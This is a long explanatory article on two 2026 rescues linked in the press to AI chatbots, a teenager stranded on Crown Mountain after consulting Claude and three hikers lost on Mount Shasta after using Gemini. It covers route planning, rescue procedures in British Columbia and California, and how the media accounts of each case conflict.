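# Hikers Stranded After Using AI Chatbots to Plan Their Routes

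## How hikers plan routes and what a chatbot adds

On October 4, 2026, a helicopter crew lifted a 16-year-old hiker from a cliff on Crown Mountain, north of Vancouver, British Columbia, and news stories across Canada and the United States said an AI chatbot had led him there. *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (Haro, 2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had sent him "way off course". The hiker soon disputed part of this, according to *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Haro, 2026). He said he had spent three days working out the route with Google Maps and the app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack, and had taken a wrong turn by accident.

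A chatbot is a program, such as Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions in conversation. The Crown Mountain call-out is one of several that people have connected with chatbots since 2023; another involved three hikers on Mount Shasta, in northern California, who had relied on Gemini. An "AI-linked rescue" is any case in which the hiker or the rescuers say that an AI tool played a part in planning or navigation, whether or not the tool caused the trouble. It is often hard to tell whether the tool was the cause, because a hiker can take each part of a plan from a different source.

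### What a hiker needs to know

A hiker planning a route first needs to know where it runs, where it forks, and which forks lead somewhere dangerous. The hiker also needs to know how difficult the terrain is, what snow and weather to expect that day, how long the outing will take, how much food and water that requires, and what time to turn back if the summit is still some way off.

The parts of a route plan depend on one another, so an error in one affects the others. In July 2026 the volunteer rescue team at Lions Bay, north of Vancouver, answered a call from hikers who had used Google Maps to plan an 18-kilometre trip along the Howe Sound Crest Trail. Cyca (2026) reported in *Hiking this weekend?* that the map showed a time of 5 hours and 13 minutes. The trip can take 8 to 14 hours, and people often spread it over two or three days. A party that leaves at 9 a.m. and relies on the map expects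 to finish shortly after 2 p.m. Realistically, it would finish between 5 p.m. and 11 p.m., hours after eating its lunch and possibly without a headlamp, which hikers may not pack if they expect to be down by early afternoon.

The turn-back time matters because the summit is only about halfway. Lions Bay Search and Rescue's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a typical day that ends in a call for help. People start between 8 and 10 a.m., reach the top around noon, get hurt or exhausted on the way down, and call between 3 and 6 p.m.

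Trail conditions go out of date faster than other route information. In early May 2026, the temperature near Lions Bay reached 27°C while snow still lay on the higher ground. The team warned about this combination in *LBSAR Urges Caution as Spring Conditions Create Early Season Risks* (2026). An accurate description of a trail there in August would have been of little use to someone hiking it in those conditions.

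On a marked trail, signs, paint or a worn path show the way and the hiker walks upright. A scramble is steeper and rougher, and hikers need their hands in places, but most go without a rope. Technical terrain is steep enough that climbers normally use ropes and protective equipment. North American climbers rate difficulty from class 1 (walking on a path) through class 3 (scrambling) to class 5 (roped rock climbing). On class 4 terrain, the moves are fairly easy but a fall can kill.

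The upper boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest, because experienced people often climb the easier class 5 routes unroped. An accident report in OpenBeta's *What we can learn from the weirdest climbing rescue of 2024* describes a group of nine on one such route, the East Face of Teewinot Mountain in Wyoming's Grand Teton National Park. Near the summit, a 47-year-old woman who was climbing unroped fell about 150 feet to her death. "Low 5th class" may sound easy to a walker who strays onto ground like this, but the grade is easy by climbers' standards.

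### Four places to find it out

Hikers have long had guidebooks and rangers, and more recently general maps and trail apps. Chatbots are the newcomer.

| Source | What it contains | How it stays current |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidebooks and rangers | A description and grade from someone who knows the route; from rangers, recent snow and hazards | New editions come years apart; rangers update through the season |
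| General maps, such as Google Maps | Roads, many paths, distances, estimated walking times | The company revises the map, but it carries little about snow or the state of a trail |
| Trail apps, such as AllTrails | Recorded hiking routes on a map, usually with the user's own position, plus reviews | Users add recordings and comments, so busy trails get fresh reports and quiet ones may not |
| Chatbots | Whatever their training text or a web search supplies, recombined into one answer | Training text stops at a fixed date; a search can add newer pages |

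Of these, only a ranger can look at the mountain on the morning of the hike and ask the hiker questions in return. On Mount Shasta, the US Forest Service employs climbing rangers who post updates on conditions and talk to people at the trailhead. "A lot of what we do happens before anything goes wrong," their lead ranger, Nick Meyers, said. But a ranger at one trailhead meets only the people who pass it, and many mountains have no ranger.

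General maps are designed for getting around towns, though they include some mountain paths. Cyca explains that Google Maps bases walking times on standard walking speeds and doesn't account for steep climbs, scrambling, loose rock or finding the way. Its estimate for the Howe Sound Crest trip implies a pace of roughly 3.5 kilometres an hour, while hikers who need 8 to 14 hours average between 1.3 and 2.3 kilometres an hour.

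Trail apps come closer to what a hiker wants. They show a recorded route and the user's position on a map, so a hiker can notice a wrong turn within minutes. Their weakness is who supplies the routes and how those people label them. A recording shows that somebody got up a route, but it is weak evidence that a walker could. According to Grand Teton's rescue report, reproduced by OpenBeta, the park's rangers have seen more and more technical climbs on hiking apps and websites, many of them class 4 and class 5 routes wrongly listed as hikes. The rangers advise climbers to get route information from other climbers and from climbing-specific sources.

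A chatbot, by contrast, uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Given a question, the model calculates which words or parts of words could plausibly come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training adjusted billions of numbers inside the model to fit guidebook passages, trip reports, forum arguments and other text. When asked for the way up a mountain, a chatbot without a web search produces a description that fits the patterns in that material rather than looking up the original texts. The description may well be right for a famous trail that thousands of people have written about, but the training text may have included little about an obscure ridge. In either case, the model has no information about last night's snow.

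When a chatbot searches the web, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine and copies text from some of the resulting pages into the model's input. The model then uses that text to write its answer. Some chatbots can query a map service in a similar way. Searching helps a good deal with current conditions and usually gives the hiker links to open. But the model still composes the wording, so it can merge two routes or drop a warning. It may also repeat a source's error, such as listing a rock climb as a hike.

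A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. A chatbot can describe an invented trail junction as fluently as a real one, which is one reason bad route advice is hard to spot. Maria Masiar, a search manager with the Lions Bay team, told Cyca that AI is "pulling from unknown sources, and those sources aren't always correct". That is fair when a chatbot answers from its training alone, but when it lists the pages it used, a hiker can open them to check the sources.

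A chatbot mainly adds convenience to the older tools. A hiker can type in a start time, a level of fitness and the contents of a backpack, and get back a route, a schedule and a packing list in one reply. The packing list deserves more trust than the route, because packing advice is much the same for most summer day hikes and anyone can compare it with a standard list. The route is specific to one mountain, and checking it takes a good map or someone who has been there. Over-reliance means following a tool's advice without the checks that its known error rate calls for, and hikers can over-rely on a trail app or a guidebook too.

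Many people now plan this way. In *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026), Grand Teton's superintendent says the share of park visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Travel information includes restaurants and opening hours, so the share who ask a chatbot for a route up a mountain is presumably smaller.

### How a rescue works in British Columbia

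Authorities call out search and rescue teams, often made up of volunteers, to find and recover people in the wild. British Columbia has 78 volunteer ground teams with more than 3,200 members, and they responded to about 1,940 incidents in 2025, according to the BC Search and Rescue Association (2026).

The teams cannot deploy on their own authority. A hiker in trouble calls 911, and the dispatcher passes the call to the responsible agency. Under Emergency Management BC's *Search and Rescue Policy* (2008), which the province revised in 2020, which agency is responsible depends partly on whether anyone is hurt. The police may request volunteers for people in distress only if those people are uninjured, so they would normally handle a hiker who is stuck on a ledge but unhurt. For a medical rescue, the ambulance service makes the request, or in some areas the fire department. The agency contacts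 the province's Emergency Coordination Centre, which issues a task number to the nearest suitable team. The task number gives the volunteers workers' compensation and liability cover while they are out.

Hikers without a phone signal can start the same process with a satellite device, though the alert takes a longer path. According to the BC Search and Rescue Association, it goes through a commercial monitoring company to the military and coast guard's joint rescue centre in Victoria, and then to the Emergency Coordination Centre.

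Search managers then gather details, try to use the phone to locate the caller, and page their members, who leave work or dinner and drive to a meeting point. Lions Bay Search and Rescue advises callers to stay where they are and expect to wait three to five hours, sometimes longer. Its typical callout takes about five hours in all, and roughly one in six lasts 12 hours or more.

A helicopter shortens a rescue when it can fly. *Rescue on Mount Brunswick Highlights Challenges of Low Cloud Ceilings*, the rescue team's account, describes an injured hiker who was well above a layer of cloud at around 700 metres. The helicopter approached from another side and set a ground team down below the cloud. The team hiked up, gave pain medication, prepared the patient to be moved, and waited until the cloud lifted in the afternoon and a helicopter could hoist the patient out.

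People who are rescued pay nothing for the rescue, including any helicopter. The province covers flying time, mileage, meals and damaged equipment, according to Coquitlam Search and Rescue's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The volunteers are unpaid, and their teams also depend on donations and grants. An ambulance to hospital does cost money. The Lions Bay team puts the charge at C$80 for a resident with provincial health coverage and C$848 by road for someone without it. The rescue association opposes charging anyone for a rescue, whatever the cause. It argues in *No Charge For Search & Rescue* (2021) that fear of a bill makes people call later, which makes a rescue more likely to end badly. The Lions Bay volunteers have seen American visitors run from them and try to hide in the bushes because they expected to be charged.

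### How a rescue works in California

In California the county sheriff is in charge of search and rescue. *Law Enforcement Mutual Aid Search and Rescue Annex* (Baldwin, 2021), the state's manual, sets out the exceptions. In San Francisco the police chief is in charge, and places such as national parks run their own operations. In national forests the federal government and the county share responsibility, but the sheriff usually leads, with support from forest staff.

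A rescue on Mount Shasta can involve several agencies. At 12:21 p.m. on April 27, 2024, a climber who had just survived an avalanche called 911 from 12,200 feet with a broken thighbone. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Mount Shasta Wilderness Incident Narratives 2024* records that the Siskiyou County sheriff's dispatchers alerted the Forest Service climbing rangers and asked the California Highway Patrol for air support. The Highway Patrol has helicopters equipped for searches, with medically trained crew.

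If a county runs short of people or equipment, it can ask others for help through the state while keeping command of the operation. An October 2026 rescue of a climber on Shasta needed about 30 people, including five teenagers from Marin County, near San Francisco. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Bay Area Rescuers Brave High Wind, Falling Rock* that the climber had fallen into a crevasse after reaching the summit and that dangerous weather kept helicopters away.

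The county that carries out a rescue pays for it first, under section 26614 of the California Government Code. If the rescued person lives in another California county, section 26614.5 requires the home county to repay all reasonable costs above $100. The home county can bill its resident only under narrow conditions set by the California Legislature's *AB 896* (2015), now in section 26614.6 of the code and the section after it. The person must be at least 16, the rescue must have required extraordinary methods, and it must have been caused by an intentional and knowing violation of the law that led to a criminal conviction. The county also needs a local ordinance allowing such bills, and may not collect from people who cannot pay. Unless the conviction is for a felony, the limit is $12,000, adjusted for inflation. Following a chatbot's route is not a crime, so a resident who did only that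 would owe the county nothing under these rules.

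## The rescue of a 16-year-old on Crown Mountain, October 2026

Crown Mountain stands behind Grouse Mountain, a ski hill on the northern edge of Vancouver's suburbs. A gondola carries sightseers and hikers up Grouse. From there, hikers heading to Crown still have to descend into the gap between the two mountains and climb the far side, though the gondola makes Crown look close. The back of Crown has cliffs that climbers go up with ropes. The 16-year-old set out to make the round trip alone in a day.

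People agree on most of what happened to the 16-year-old but disagree about what Claude had to do with it, and a reader's view probably depends on which news story they saw. The coverage seems to come mainly from four original reports. CTV News and the local paper North Shore News quoted the search manager, and The New York Times and CBC News then interviewed the 16-year-old himself. Many other outlets retold one or more of these reports, changing some details.

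### The day on the mountain

He left home in downtown Vancouver at 7:30 a.m., according to 凤凰网's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Times interview. According to Haro, he took the gondola at 8. He expected the trip from Grouse to Crown and back to take about eight hours, so he would have finished around 4 p.m.

The 16-year-old was an air cadet with survival training, Haro wrote, and a certified belayer, meaning he knew how to manage a rope to stop a climber's fall. He had experience in indoor climbing gyms. His pack weighed about nine kilograms, according to InternetUA's *16-річний хлопець довірився ШІ та застряг на краю прірви* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the Times interview. Вильтовский's *«Вышка» в реальной жизни*, a Russian summary of the North Shore News story, listed a headlamp, a power bank and a windbreaker among the pack's contents.

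His planned route went down to Crown Pass, up the Crater Slabs and through the Crown Couloir. A pass is the low point between two peaks, slabs are sheets of smooth, tilted rock, and a couloir is a steep gully. Judging by the names alone, the route is much harder than a walk.

He told CBC that before he got through the couloir, he accidentally turned onto an unmarked route that led to the Widowmaker Arete. The arete, a narrow ridge of rock, is a well-known technical climb of ten pitches. A pitch is the stretch that one climber leads before stopping to bring up a partner, so it can be no longer than the rope.

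凤凰网 reported that he had mistaken the arete, a ridge, for the couloir, a gully, and InternetUA attributed the wrong turn to a lack of landmarks. Ridges and gullies alternate on a large rock face, and someone standing underneath sees only the first stretch of each, so the two can be confused. "There's no warnings," he told CBC, and climbing routes do not have signs at the bottom to turn walkers away.

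The first few hours went well. Then he gradually realized he was off course, and he kept going until the rock was too steep and smooth to continue. By then he couldn't retrace his steps either. Climbing down is usually harder than climbing up, because the feet go first and the climber can't easily see where to put them. A person without a rope can therefore climb into a place they can't leave, even if each move on the way up was manageable. His experience climbing in gyms may have made this worse, since a hiker who had never climbed would probably have stopped lower down.

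He reached a ledge about five feet wide and phoned his mother, who told CBC that he wasn't frantic. He told her he thought he had made a wrong turn and would have to call North Shore Rescue, the volunteer team that covers these mountains. "I've climbed too high, and I can't get back down," she recalled him saying. She urged him never to go into the mountains alone, according to InternetUA. He then called the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who brought in the team. He stayed where he was, which was one of the things the search manager thought he had done right, according to Вильтовский.

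Accounts of his position on the cliff differ. Haro placed him at the base of the Widowmaker, while El Imparcial's *Un adolescente de 16 años terminó atrapado en un acantilado* (2026) reported that he was trapped on a 500-metre cliff. Ten pitches can add up to several hundred metres, so 500 metres may be a fair figure for the whole cliff, but it is unlikely to be the height he had climbed. "The base" presumably means the foot of the roped climb, which he reached by scrambling up ground he couldn't descend.

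North Shore Rescue members happened to be training nearby that day. The team still needed about three hours to work out the rescue, according to Вильтовский. Libertad Digital's *Un adolescente de 16 años queda al borde del abismo* (2026) instead described three hours of helicopter manoeuvres, which looks like a loose version of the same figure.

The 16-year-old was so close to the rock wall that the helicopter's rotor blades, which extend well beyond its body, might have struck it if the pilot had flown up to him. So the crew lowered two rescuers to a spot above the ledge. According to the team's debrief, which Haro quotes, the rescuers built an anchor, a point in the rock strong enough to hold their weight. One rescuer went to the 16-year-old on a rope while the other belayed, placed more equipment to guard against a fall, and moved him to a place that the helicopter could reach. He was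 aboard by 6:30 p.m.

That left little daylight, since the sun sets over Vancouver at about 6:45 p.m. in early October. If the three hours ended with the pickup, he called for help at around 3:30 p.m. A call an hour later might have meant a night on the ledge or a rescue in the dark.

InternetUA reported that other hikers gave him a granola bar and a space blanket before the crew arrived. This seems doubtful, because rescuers needed ropes to reach his ledge. The rescuers may well have given him the food and blanket, with the story changing in translation.

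The date is uncertain too. Haro put the rescue on October 4, a Sunday. Both retellings of the Times interview say the hiker left home on a Saturday, and 凤凰网 gives the date as October 3. October 3 is more likely, because the Times spoke to the hiker, while Haro relied on CTV's story and a Facebook post by the rescue team and may have mistaken the date of the post for the date of the rescue. The team's log of the call would settle it.

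### The first reports and the search manager's remarks

The first stories blamed AI for the stranding. On October 5, the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup published *B.C. teen stranded on cliff after having AI plan his route* (2026) with the summary "That's one way to learn not to blindly follow what AI tells you." *Teenage AI Meat Proxy Stranded on "Widowmaker" Mountain After Following AI Instructions* (Tangermann, 2026) appeared a day later, with a headline that casts the 16-year-old as a body carrying out AI instructions. On October 7, Haro wrote that artificial intelligence had "sent him on a wayward path".

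Tangermann and Haro both cited CTV News but disagreed about when Claude misdirected the 16-year-old. Tangermann wrote that Claude led him off the trail on his way back down. In Haro's version, the mistake came on the way to the summit. The teenager asked Claude for a route at the top of the gondola, and it directed him to Crown Pass, the Crater Slabs and the Crown Couloir "before sending him way off course". The teenager's own later account supports Haro on this point. The disagreement suggests that neither writer had a clear picture of what Claude had told the teenager, so both accounts call for caution.

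Paul Markey, the search manager who ran the rescue for North Shore Rescue, told CTV that "a fall would have resulted in significant injury or potentially death." He said that Claude, the chatbot, had never been in that area, on that route or outdoors at all. He advised hikers to research and learn an area for themselves, and to combine that knowledge with training and navigation skills. Outlets in several languages repeated his remarks.

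Markey also spoke to the Times, which gave his age as 67. He said he told the 16-year-old directly that Claude knew nothing about the terrain and that a hiker has to use common sense in weighing its suggestions. So the two of them discussed Claude, most likely on the day of the rescue. The chatbot probably got into the news because the badly frightened teenager mentioned it to Markey, who mentioned it to reporters, and by the second or third retelling it had become the cause of the accident. No outlet has reported this sequence, but it fits what Markey and the 16-year-old each said.

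Markey's statement about Claude is true and is a good reason to check a chatbot's directions against a more reliable source. But it isn't evidence of whether the directions Claude gave in this case were correct, because a chatbot with no outdoor experience can still repeat an accurate route description written by someone who has that experience.

Much of what Markey said was about the 16-year-old rather than AI. He thought the teenager was well prepared for ordinary hiking but not for climbing this difficult. He told CTV that the trip was "certainly not something you should be doing any time on your own". Markey also called him a good, adventurous kid who was very scared and thankful. Going alone mattered a great deal, because a companion might have questioned the turn or suggested going back when the ground first looked wrong. Many of the stories that led with Claude gave this little or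 no space.

Rescuers around Vancouver had already seen problems with hikers finding routes by phone. The Star-Telegram reported that North Shore Rescue believed a hiker it rescued from nearby Mount Fromme in November 2023 had followed a trail on Google Maps that didn't exist. Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025) covered the Lions Bay team's April 2025 warning about ChatGPT and Google Maps. Journalists also had a recent comparison in the Mount Shasta rescue, which had happened only weeks earlier, and both Tangermann and Вильтовский presented Crown Mountain as another case of the same kind.

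### What the 16-year-old said

The Times published its interview on October 7 or 8. "It was my mistake," he said, as InternetUA rendered his words, and he did not hold Claude responsible. But InternetUA's retelling of the interview said he had planned the route with the chatbot. 凤凰网's retelling said he had already been up Crown, wanted a new way to the top, and used Claude, along with Google Maps and AllTrails, to try to work one out. 凤凰网 added that the Times had not explained which information came from which tool.

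He told the Times that AI was fine for business or studying, but that he would never again use it to choose a hiking route. Anthropic did not respond to the paper's request for comment.

In the CBC interview, which Haro described on October 9, he said Claude had a smaller role, mostly helping with packing, and that the route came from his three days with Google Maps and AllTrails. He said people were wrong to think that he had planned to climb the Widowmaker or that the AI had "coerced" him onto it, and that those who judged him were being "really unfair".

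He and his mother worried that the attention to AI would put other people off hiking. He had another hike planned for that weekend and told the Times he hopes to become the youngest Canadian to climb Everest.

### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | First reports, October 5 to 7 | Times interview, as others retold it | CBC interview, as Haro retold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the route? | Claude (Haro) | He did, with Claude's help (InternetUA) and also with Google Maps and AllTrails (凤凰网) | He did, over three days with Google Maps and AllTrails |
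| When did he consult Claude? | At the top of the gondola (Haro) | While planning; no place given | While packing, so before he left home |
| How did he get onto the Widowmaker? | Claude sent him off course (Haro) or led him off the trail on the way down (Tangermann) | He took a wrong turn, mistaking the arete for the couloir (凤凰网) | He took a wrong turn onto an unmarked route |
| Had he climbed Crown before? | Not mentioned | Yes (凤凰网), though this route was new to him (InternetUA) | Not mentioned |

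On the last of these points, InternetUA and 凤凰网 do not conflict. InternetUA reported that he was on this route for the first time, though a reader could take that to mean he had never been up Crown. 凤凰网 reported that he had reached the summit before and wanted a different way up.

It is harder to tell when he consulted Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot what to pack does so at home, but he might have used it more than once, asking about packing earlier in the week and about the route at the top of the gondola. Using it "mostly" for packing is consistent with that. If he did ask at the top, a question such as "Which way is Crown Pass?" would have been a small check on a plan he had already made. Asking for a whole route would mean that he still had none after three days of planning, which is hard to believe.

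His two interviews are somewhat inconsistent about whether Claude helped choose the route. He told CBC that he had worked out the route with other tools, but he told the Times that he would never use AI to choose a route again, which suggests he had asked it for more than a packing list. The two accounts fit together most naturally if Claude contributed something to the route, perhaps by suggesting or describing the Crown Couloir, and he worked out most of it with Google Maps and AllTrails. Two weeks later, Peterson similarly wrote that the teenager had used Claude to help plan the trip and had also consulted Google Maps and AllTrails.

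His account of the wrong turn is fairly credible, because he said in both interviews that the mistake was his. The press had already blamed the chatbot, and he could have avoided blame by agreeing. He may still have had reasons to play down the chatbot's role, since by the time he spoke to CBC, strangers around the world were laughing at him for obeying it.

Neither he nor anyone else appears to have published his conversation with Claude, which would be the best evidence. Without it, it is impossible to know what he asked, whether Claude proposed the Crown Couloir or only described it after he brought it up, whether it searched the web, and whether it warned him about the terrain or about going alone. The accounts also don't mention which version of Claude he used, or whether he had AllTrails open on the mountain, which might have alerted him to the wrong turn.

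### Three explanations

The places that Haro listed count against the first reports' claim that the 16-year-old ended up on the Widowmaker by following a wrong route from Claude. Crown Pass, the Crater Slabs and the Crown Couloir make up the route he intended to take, which doesn't include the Widowmaker. Haro described the error only as "way off course" and cited no instruction from Claude that would have taken the boy there.

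A subtler version of this explanation is harder to rule out. Claude could have named the right couloir but described the way into it badly, for example by inventing a landmark or putting the entrance on the wrong side of a ridge. A hiker who followed that description would end up in the wrong place and sincerely remember the wrong turn as his own mistake. The other tools could have misled the teenager in the same way. Google Maps had shown a nonexistent trail on a neighbouring mountain three years earlier, and a recording on AllTrails can be inaccurate or misleading. Hardly anyone seems to have asked whether one of these tools was at fault, even after he named them.

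A second possibility, that the route was real but too hard for him, explains only part of what happened. A steep gully above rock slabs is a serious undertaking for a 16-year-old on his own, and Haro acknowledged in a follow-up that the intended route "wasn't an easy one". If Claude did recommend the Crown Couloir to a teenager hiking alone, that was poor advice even if every detail was correct. But he didn't get stuck in the couloir. The difficulty of the plan explains why his wrong turn was so dangerous, since he was already among cliffs when he made it, but not why he made it.

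The remaining explanation is that he had a workable route and left it by mistake. This is his own account, and it fits the rest of the evidence best. It explains why he was on a climb he hadn't planned, and it matches what he told his mother from the ledge, before the story made the news. It also accounts for his own decision to keep climbing after he noticed that things looked wrong. People using paper maps do this too, because turning round means admitting that the last hour was wasted, and the trail might reappear within a few metres.

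Most likely, an able and fairly well-equipped teenager went alone to try a difficult new route, mistook one rock feature for another, and climbed past the point where he could get down. Claude may have suggested or described part of the route. The claim that it directed him to the Widowmaker is the least well supported of those made about Claude, though the unpublished conversation could still show that it did.

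Claude may even have helped. The teenager said he had used it mostly for packing, and Markey gave him credit for his equipment, among other things. But a headlamp and a windbreaker are standard items, and an air cadet might well have brought them without asking anyone.

### The headlines after he spoke

Haro wrote the clearest correction. Two days after reporting that Claude had sent the 16-year-old off course, he published the CBC interview under a headline about AI not being to blame. He didn't say outright that the earlier report was his, writing only that "it was reported" that Claude had led the hiker astray, but he did link to it. On October 10, 凤凰网 reported in a single headline that the 16-year-old had got stuck after using Claude to plan a route and that he later said he didn't blame the AI.

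Some outlets elsewhere kept the original angle after the interviews. InternetUA drew on the Times story in which the teenager took the blame, but its headline was about a boy who had trusted AI. On October 9, Lenta.ru's *Подросток в одиночку отправился на гору по маршруту ИИ* (2026) reported that a teenager had gone up a mountain alone on a route from an AI. The same day, the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) promised a "shocking twist" in its story about someone who climbed a hill because he believed an AI. The German broadcaster ntv was more careful. The main headline of its *Jugendlicher muss von Felsvorsprung gerettet werden* (2026) is neutral, saying only that a youth had to be rescued from a ledge. Above the headline, ntv asks whether AI led him astray, and its summary attributes the claim that he used Claude to media reports.

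Spanish-language coverage appeared even later. El Imparcial mentioned AI in its October 13 headline, but the sentence directly below gave a fuller and roughly accurate account that included Claude, Google Maps, AllTrails and a wrong turn. On October 16, more than a week after the Times interview, Libertad Digital still described the teenager as at the edge of the abyss after using AI to plan a "quiet excursion", though the trip was an eight-hour route over Crown Pass.

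Many of these headlines are hard to call false. They said the 16-year-old got stuck on a cliff after using AI to plan a hike, and he told the Times that both things happened. But readers take "after" to mean "because of", and headlines that left out AllTrails and the wrong turn gave them no reason to think otherwise. Haro's first article and Tangermann's went further and stated outright that one event caused the other. The 16-year-old disputed this stronger claim.

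The correction spread less widely than the claim, which is unsurprising because the chatbot was the reason papers in Madrid and Hyderabad ran the story. Without it, this was a local story about a hiker who took a wrong turn and got home safely. Most of the outlets abroad were also rewriting other people's reports, so what they published depended on whether they had picked up the CTV version or one of the interviews. By October 23, when Peterson described the case in High Country News, a magazine about the American West, her account included the coverage itself. She wrote that stories focusing on Claude had gone viral across Canada and the United States, and that the hiker had later said he had used other tools too.

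## The rescue of three hikers on Mount Shasta, August 2026

Five weeks before the Crown Mountain rescue, three young men from Roseville, near Sacramento, spent a night lost on Mount Shasta after planning their climb partly with Google's Gemini. The evidence against the chatbot is stronger in this case because the hikers said they had relied on it too much. The county sheriff's office and the Forest Service also published times and elevations for the climb, so readers can compare the plan with what happened.

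Mount Shasta is a 14,179-foot volcano, and the men chose its easiest route, Clear Creek. Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's route description, *Clear Creek*, describes the lower three quarters as a moderate hike and the rest as easy climbing. No official trail leads to the top. Climbers follow an unsigned, boot-worn path that splits into several strands in places once the snow melts, as a climbing ranger explained in the center's *Clear Creek Route via CC Trailhead* (2020). The route follows a ridge above Mud Creek Canyon, a deep glacial valley, and higher up, above a landmark called Mushroom Rock, it crosses loose rock with some class 3 and class 4 scrambling.

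Local rangers use the term "casual day syndrome" to describe how people relax on Clear Creek because it is the easy route and then stray onto steeper ground. Both people who died on the mountain in 2025 were on this route, according to the U.S. Forest Service (2025).

### The climb and the night in the canyon

FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives the fullest timeline, based on a Forest Service press release. The three left the trailhead on Saturday, August 29, reached the springs at the head of Clear Creek around 8 p.m., and camped there at about 8,400 feet. They had about seven hours to eat, pack and sleep before setting out for the summit with daypacks at 3 a.m. on Sunday.

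The three hikers climbed slowly. At around 1 p.m. they were at 11,000 feet, where they debated turning back but decided to go on. About two hours later they rested at Mushroom Rock, at 12,800 feet, and talked to two other climbing parties. One advised them to turn around, and the other encouraged them to continue. The three weren't feeling great by then, but they kept going.

The sheriff's office and the Forest Service say the men reached the summit at about 7 p.m., while Peterson says 7:30. The sun sets there at about 7:40 p.m. in late August, so they had at most 40 minutes of daylight for a descent of nearly 5,800 feet.

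On the way down, the phone they were using to navigate died, and FOX Weather reported in a caption that their backup battery also failed. At about 8 p.m. they called 911, evidently on another phone, to ask for directions. The Forest Service says they had already left the route by then, while the sheriff's office says they wandered off after the call. One of the men, who had put his headlamp away to save its battery, lost his footing at roughly 11,500 feet and hurt his knee. Around midnight they stopped at about 11,000 feet in Mud Creek Canyon, without enough warm clothing or a bivy, a light emergency shelter that a person can crawl into.

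Forest Service climbing rangers reached the three men at 9:30 on Monday morning. A California Highway Patrol helicopter tried twice to hoist them out, but strong winds prevented it both times, so they walked down with the rangers, helped by the county's search and rescue volunteers. They reached their camp around 3 p.m., 36 hours after leaving it with enough food and water for eight hours, and got to the trailhead at about 6:30 p.m.

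### What the hikers said about Gemini

After their rescue, the men told a deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for their route and packing list. The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office called this a "critical misstep" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). According to the statement, Gemini advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required", especially once the climb had stretched to several days.

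None of the accounts gives the amount of supplies that Gemini recommended or that the men carried. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how bad the advice was, because part of the shortage came from an unplanned night out. Few people pack full meals for a second day when they expect to sleep in camp, although the Forest Service said afterwards that climbers on Shasta should carry enough for "a long day or two".

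The men probably packed too little food and water even for the day as planned. They had enough for eight hours, and if that covered only the way up, they had nothing for the way down. The springs where they camped are the route's only source of water, according to Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Clear Creek* (2022), so they had to carry all their water from there. Hikers often allow about half a litre an hour. By that rule, each man needed four litres for eight hours, about six for a normal climb and descent, and eight just for the 16 hours it took to reach the top.

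*Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that the hikers told rangers Gemini had also recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats "take too long to digest". This is ordinary advice for a few hours of hard exercise, since the body can use sugar quickly, but it suits a very long day less well. Fat holds more than twice as much energy per gram as carbohydrate, so a bag of nuts lasts longer than the same weight of sweets. The choice of food was probably a minor problem compared with the quantity, and both may have come from the same assumption about how long the men would be out.

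Much less is known about the route advice. The three had also used YouTube and AllTrails, and the phone that died was the one with AllTrails on it. No report describes a wrong direction from Gemini. The men found their way up an unmarked route, partly in the dark, and lost it on the way down after their navigation failed. As on Crown Mountain, there is no good evidence that a chatbot's directions led anyone to the place where rescuers found them.

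The men also camped in the wrong place, inside a protected zone around the springs where camping is prohibited, according to local news coverage quoted by the American Alpine Institute. Rangers do suggest camping near the springs, but at least 200 feet away from them. A summary that shortens this to "camp at the springs" could lead someone to camp inside the protected zone. Nobody has reported whether the men got the idea from Gemini or a video, or chose the site by how it looked when they arrived at dusk.

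ABC News reported that Google had not replied to its request for comment. According to Complex's *Three Novice Hikers Rescued From Mount Shasta After Trusting AI*, Google announced a survival series with YouTube star Jimmy Donaldson's company days after the rescue. Teams in the series use Gemini to navigate extreme environments.

### Where the eight hours came from

Nearly every report mentions an eight-hour plan, but they disagree about what it covered. The sheriff's statement refers to a "planned 8 hour ascent". TechRadar's *Google Gemini error leaves California climbers stranded* also says the men expected to reach the peak by 11 a.m., though the writer may have just added eight hours to the 3 a.m. start. Engadget's *PSA* calls it an "eight-hour trek", which could mean the whole outing. In *3 Climbers Rescued After Using AI To Help Summit Mount Shasta*, the local radio reporter Gibson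 wrote that Gemini had given bad advice about how long it takes to go up and back.

The eight hours probably referred to the ascent alone. A deputy from the sheriff's office spoke to the men, and an eight-hour round trip would have been very unrealistic for beginners. With three hours allowed for the descent, they would have had to climb more than 1,100 feet an hour.

It is less certain that Gemini supplied the eight-hour estimate. Engadget and midian182's *Climbers asked Google Gemini how long Mount Shasta would take* both state that it did. Complex says only that Gemini "reportedly" estimated eight hours. The sheriff's statement blames Gemini for the food and water but doesn't say who planned the eight-hour ascent. FOX Weather reports that the group used AI to work out how much they would need to eat and drink "for an eight-hour climb", which could mean they already had the number and included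 it in their question. They could have found it in a video or on AllTrails, which shows estimated times for its routes.

How to judge the chatbot depends on whether Gemini or the hikers came up with the eight-hour estimate. If the men asked how long the climb would take and Gemini answered eight hours, it gave three novices a time that suited fitter people. If they asked what to pack for an eight-hour climb, Gemini used a doubtful number without checking it, and the men packed accordingly. The conversation would settle this, but neither the hikers nor the authorities seem to have published it. Gemini probably gave the estimate, since several outlets report that it did and the hikers don't seem to have disputed it, but some of those outlets were plainly copying one another.

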